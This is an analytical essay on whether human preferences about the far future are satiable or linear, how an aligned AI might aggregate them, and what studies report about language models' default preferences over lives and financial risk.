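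It is unclear how to justify giving the linear want a 1% share. Moorhouse and MacAskill face the same problem when they consider how to act if you are unsure which moral view is right. One option is to fix the linear want's share of the value of the best possible future. But in the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Keeping the share at 1% would have meant deciding that each galaxy suddenly mattered a billionth as much as before, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. The other option is to fix the value of each extra galaxy, just as Ben's linear term has a fixed weight of one millionth. The linear part then grows with the universe and outweighs everything else once there are enough resources. In Ben's case, the linear term passes ln(c) at about 17 million times present consumption,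 and at 10<sup>12</sup> times it supplies more than 99.99% of his utility.

Human evidence is nearly useless for settling whether a weak wish for more happy people should count per person or as a share of the number possible. People have never had to decide this, because the number of people they could affect has always been small.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two other ways a limited goal could use unlimited resources. An AI that wants a particular car to be red might never be completely certain that it is, and might use all its resources to become slightly more certain. It might also build ever larger defences in case distant aliens came to repaint the car. People have similar wants, such as keeping their children safe. At high confidence, extra certainty adds little value, since moving from 99.9% to 99.99% can add at most a thousandth of the total. But if a civilisation around one star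 would probably be conquered, even someone with modest wants would have a strong reason to settle many more stars for defence, although she wouldn't value them for their own sake.

### What physics allows

A linear want would be infinitely demanding only if there were infinite resources to meet it, and Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that resources are finite. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would end up 10<sup>860</sup> times its present size. Even if people could instantly turn all the mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> human beings, ignoring the need for food and air, and each produced $1 million of value a year, their output over 100,000 years would amount to a return of 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each produced 10<sup>100</sup> dollars a year, the return would still be only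 0.3% a year.

Because nothing can travel faster than light, the volume of space that people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and anything growing at a constant percentage rate eventually outgrows it. Sandberg and Manheim extend this argument from money to value in general. They argue that a finite region of space can be in only finitely many states, and that the brains valuing those states are physical, so any decision can affect only a finite amount of value. They concede that new physics could prove them wrong.

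In a finite universe, finite values can represent the view that some things, such as freedom, are infinitely more important than others, such as wealth. If there is room for at most a million units of wealth, worth 1 each, we can value each unit of freedom at 1,000,001, so that no possible amount of wealth outweighs it.

In practice, then, everyone's preferences have a ceiling, but for people who value galaxies linearly it is too far away to matter. Physical limits are more useful for analyzing curves like Ana's, which have no ceiling in theory. Ana can gain at most 71 more doublings by spreading beyond our star, so we can work out what she would risk to get them. These limits don't help us tell whether a person's curve is Ana's rather than Ben's or Carla's, because hers diverges from theirs at about a million times present consumption, far below any physical limit.

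## Would an AI aligned to real human preferences aim at a wide or a narrow target?

Ana, Ben and Carla would give a powerful AI different instructions, and we can't tell from everyday behaviour which of them most people resemble. An AI that pursued human preferences might therefore accept many different futures or hardly any. People can be demanding about the amount of resources a future uses and about how it arranges them. A man who wants only one happy town needs few resources, but if he also wants everyone in it to share his religion, few possible towns would satisfy him.

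### Amount and arrangement

People with linear preferences are demanding about both, as the first section explained. Moorhouse and MacAskill reason that if each parcel of resources adds value independently of the others, some arrangement must produce the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement everywhere. The arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it is a thousand times better than ordinary happy lives, a universe full of ordinary happy lives has only a thousandth as much value as the best future.

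Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such gaps because many other things, including wealth and city sizes, have a few extreme values far above the rest. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence because people were rating memories, and an experience twice as intense may not be worth twice as much.

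If someone's wants are satiable, a wider range of resource amounts can come close to satisfying them, and waste can matter less. Suppose one star's worth of ideal lives provides 90% of the most value she could get from any number of stars. A civilisation that gets only a thousandth as much value from each star would need a thousand stars to provide the same value, and it could reach about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars. But more stars don't help if the lives they support have no value to her. If she values only lives that people have chosen for themselves, a billion galaxies of contented people engineered to obey are worth nothing to her.

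Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem by modelling the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03 and the best feasible one (the 99.9th percentile) about 0.48. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.08, a sixth of the best. Only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great, even though the model does not include scale.

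That percentage depends on the range of each factor. If every factor were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, roughly 13% of futures would be mostly great. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary people's preferences multiply like this, but many people care how strangers live. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral views on which today's world is a catastrophe, including religious views that most people follow the wrong faith and conservative views that most people violate sexual norms. Someone with such a view might have no interest in other galaxies and still give common-sense utopia a low score, because people there can live as they like.

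### Easy to please about happiness, strict about suffering

The surveys of ideal population size suggest another way preferences can be satiable but still hard to satisfy. People seemed to lose interest in extra happy lives faster than they lost their aversion to extra miserable ones.

Suppose a woman's value for happy people rises towards a ceiling of 1 and reaches 0.9 at a hundred billion people, the population of common-sense utopia. Each miserable person subtracts as much as the first happy person adds, however many miserable people there are. Common-sense utopia is mostly great for her as long as fewer than about 4% of its people are miserable. If people settle the whole Milky Way, with a hundred billion around each star, the future is mostly great only if fewer than about one in two trillion are miserable. She can tolerate around 5 billion miserable people in both cases, so the share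 who can be miserable is far smaller in a larger civilisation. An AI that served her might reasonably refuse to settle the galaxy.

However, the same surveys give reason to doubt that people are this strict. On average, people said that a world would be good overall if about 75% of its inhabitants were happy. Because that threshold is a percentage, it allows more misery in a larger population. An AI that learned from the ratings of whole civilisations would be far more cautious about expansion than one that learned from the 75% answer.

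### Whose preferences count?

An AI that serves billions of people also needs a way to combine their preferences. One way is to score each future for every person, from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, and take the average. Suppose common-sense utopia scores 0.9 for people whose preferences have a low ceiling and almost 0 for people with linear preferences. If 20% of people have linear preferences, the average is 0.72, which is above one half, so the future counts as mostly great. If more than about 44% do, the average falls below one half.

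That calculation gives everyone the same weight. If linear people counted for more, a smaller group could pull the average below one half:

| Share of people who are linear | Average score of common-sense utopia | Weight each linear person needs to bring it below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 79 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 15 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.36 | it is already below |

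Weights like these could arise without anyone choosing them. If influence follows wealth, people who care about the distant future may gain influence by saving more, as Forethought points out. If two groups started with equal wealth per person, and one group's wealth grew by 5% a year while the other's grew by 2%, the first would own 79 times as much per person after about 150 years. By then, though, somebody may already have made the main decisions about space.

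*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual theoretical argument for adding up people's preferences, economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that the AI and all the people it serves follow expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. The AI must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, but utility has no natural unit, so equal weights mean nothing until we choose a scale for each person.

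The 0-to-1 scale assumes that the best feasible future matters equally to everyone. We could instead assume that common-sense utopia matters equally to everyone and set its value at 1. The best future is then worth about 1.1 to someone with a low ceiling and 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> to someone with linear preferences. If just one of the world's eight billion people had linear preferences, the average value of the best future would be about 250 billion, and common-sense utopia would be almost worthless by comparison. I find it hard to accept that one person's preferences should outweigh everyone else's, but the arithmetic is as valid as before.

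Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale matters with an example that combines three moral views: a linear one, one with a ceiling on good and a limit on bad, and one with a ceiling on good but no limit on bad. They then compare two plans:

| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
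| Ambitious plan | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the 0-to-1 scale, the safe plan averages 0.53 across the three views and the ambitious plan about −333. Nearly all of that gap comes from the view that sets no limit on how bad a future can be, where the worst future scores −10,000. Without that view, the ambitious plan averages 0.60 and the safe plan 0.41. So a minority who are strict about suffering could decide which plan scores higher, just as the lone enthusiast for galaxies did. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer a scale that gives each view the same spread between typical outcomes, which makes the two plans almost equal.

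Companies already combine people's preferences when they train chatbots. They ask many people which of two answers is better and reward the model for giving the kind of answer people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that other researchers have shown this to be equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it. The Borda count uses the order of people's preferences but ignores their strength, and its result can depend on which other options are included.

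For example, suppose 70 voters have preferences with low ceilings, 30 have linear preferences, and the options are common-sense utopia, a coin toss between the best future and extinction, and certain extinction. In a Borda count, common-sense utopia beats the coin toss by 170 points to 130. Now add two worse gambles, with a 10% and a 0.1% chance of the best future. The linear voters rank both above common-sense utopia, while the other 70 rank both below the coin toss. The coin toss now wins by 330 to 310, although no voter has changed their ranking of the original three options.

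### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought suggests dividing the future between groups rather than averaging their preferences over one shared outcome. People satisfied with common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, even if one was much larger than the other. Under this proposal, satiable preferences make the target much wider, because satisfying them takes almost nothing away from anyone else.

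Dividing the galaxies works less well among people with linear preferences. Suppose they form ten equal camps, each with its own idea of the best use of a galaxy and no interest in the others'. Each camp gets a tenth of the galaxies and scores 0.1. The average score across everyone then falls below one half if more than about 56% of people have linear preferences, compared with a threshold of 44% when all shared one common-sense utopia. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. Even so, if one person in a thousand were an altruist, about 99% of people with linear preferences would want galaxies for other reasons. Camps could do better by finding uses that suit several of them, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

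The timing of a bargain matters too. If people divided up space today, a woman who mainly wanted a comfortable life might give up her claim to a million galaxies to get it. If she waited until she was already comfortable, her remaining wants might be linear in resources, in which case she would no longer give up her claim for so little.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In an example from Forethought, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. If she carried out even a few such threats, people who are strict about suffering could lose most of what they value. Under majority rule, most people might also ban whatever a minority wanted to do with its galaxies.

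### What would people actually ask for?

All of this assumes that somebody sets out to serve humanity's preferences as a whole. Some people who write about AI expect consumer demand to shape the future instead. They argue that companies will sell AIs that serve their buyers, because employers pay for workers who do what they ask. Alignment would then make people much richer without making them kinder, and most would keep spending their money on themselves, their families and their friends, as people in rich countries do now. If they settled other stars, they would do it for the return on investment.

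If that is right, a wide range of resource levels would hit the target, as long as people's own wants are satiable. The result may still be a poor future for others affected by those wants. Most people dislike the suffering of farm animals but eat meat anyway, and an AI that served them would supply the meat. Better technology might remove the conflict by making meat without animals, but that depends on the cost.

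The argument is good evidence about the next few decades, when most people will still want things that money can buy, but weaker evidence about what people would do with galaxies. Once someone has all the comfort she can use, even a faint wish for something less satiable can determine how the rest of her resources are used, as the earlier example of the linear altruist showed. Forethought accepts this reasoning but doubts that the faint wish will be altruistic. People might want galaxies as collector's items, more shrines to themselves, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Forethought roughly estimates that today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion they would earn from a 5% return on their $16 trillion.

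Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a future could please everyone in it and still miss most of what is valuable. People might own digital minds that enjoy serving them, for example, and see nothing wrong with it. If those minds could have lived much better lives, or if owning them is wrong, the loss could be enormous without anyone complaining. On the total view, the loss could also be enormous if people never settle the other galaxies, even if no one complains.

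Self-interest has helped to make the world rich, and Forethought considers whether it might produce the best outcome anyway. Butchers and bakers feed strangers because the strangers pay them. But people who will never exist unless someone creates them can't pay for their own happiness, so sellers have no reason to supply it.

This objection challenges human preferences as a guide to what is good, but it doesn't show that they are hard to satisfy. An AI that aimed only to please people might have a wide target, while one that aimed for the best outcome according to the total view would have a very narrow one. People who disagree about whether the target is narrow may therefore agree about what humans want but disagree about whether an AI should want the same.

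Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. They say "preferences" can mean what someone wants for herself, what she thinks best after considering everyone, or the answers she gives in a company's survey. For example, most users might say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, even if they would oppose it after considering the law and the writers. The same person could be satiable about her own comfort but not about the number of happy people, so an AI would draw a different conclusion about scale from each kind of preference. The judgements that train chatbots are about things like which answer is more helpful, and they probably contain almost no information about whether people are satiable in either respect.

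People's preferences also change as they adapt to their circumstances, and some of their options may be impossible to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should help its user, admit when it doesn't know what she would prefer, and refuse to harm others. The researchers also propose that the people an AI affects should negotiate its standards, and that there should be many AIs with different jobs rather than a single system that maximises humanity's total satisfaction.

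On this proposal, an AI could succeed in a great many futures, because it would follow rules rather than try to build an ideal universe. This is a good way to avoid the worst results of a mistaken average, but someone still has to decide whether to settle other galaxies and who should own them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a ranking of every outcome, which seems right for cars and chatbots. But a rule for dividing galaxies would affect people with linear preferences so much that it might be as hard to agree on as the ranking.

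### What language models prefer

People can't specify in advance what an AI should do in every situation, so its own default preferences may fill the gaps. If its instructions didn't specify the scale of the future to aim for, those defaults could matter a great deal.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the default preferences of 23 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They showed each model pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $500,000 or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which it preferred. From these choices, they estimated the utility each model assigned to every outcome. Larger models contradicted themselves less often, and the utility they assigned to a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results.

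To study quantities, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of units N of a good, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where a and b are constants for each good. The curve often fitted very closely. It has the same shape as Ana's, with steeply diminishing returns and no ceiling. But they removed goods that the curve fitted badly, which makes it look more successful than it was. The curve also can't describe a gamble that might save nobody, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

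They also used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. This is alarming, but the ratio partly reflects how little the model's preferences change with the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference between their b values divided by a. A difference of 0.5 gives a rate of about 1.6 if a is 1, and about 12 if a is 0.2. A slight preference for one country can therefore produce a huge exchange rate when a is small. The shoppers' answers in the bird survey would give equally strange rates if we analyzed them the same way.

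All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. More recent work has concentrated on risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. A typical choice was between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. By a standard approximation, someone investing all her wealth would choose the safer one only if her η was above about 4.7. Every model was averse to risk, but the degree varied by developer.

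The models ranked investments consistently, but Buchanan and Foster found that the strength of the models' preferences was less stable. Moving an option to a different place on the list, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse than another, could change how much a model valued an option. People's answers about lives and gambles shift similarly with the wording.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found two models more risk-averse than people who had answered the same survey. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), versions of GPT and Gemini were more cautious than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model were strongly inclined to take risks. The studies used different tasks and models, so they don't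 directly contradict Buchanan and Foster. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models' level of caution, relative to other models, stays similar across very different tasks.

None of these results shows whether a model would want more galaxies. Investment choices can't distinguish Ana's curve from Carla's in a model any better than in a person, and the sums involved are tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy.

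Developers can change these defaults, however. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. A language model played the citizens, so the result shows that a model's preferences can change but is much weaker evidence that they became more human. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely. A company could probably build an AI with an ordinary person's taste for risk, but it would first have to decide which of the conflicting estimates of that taste to use.
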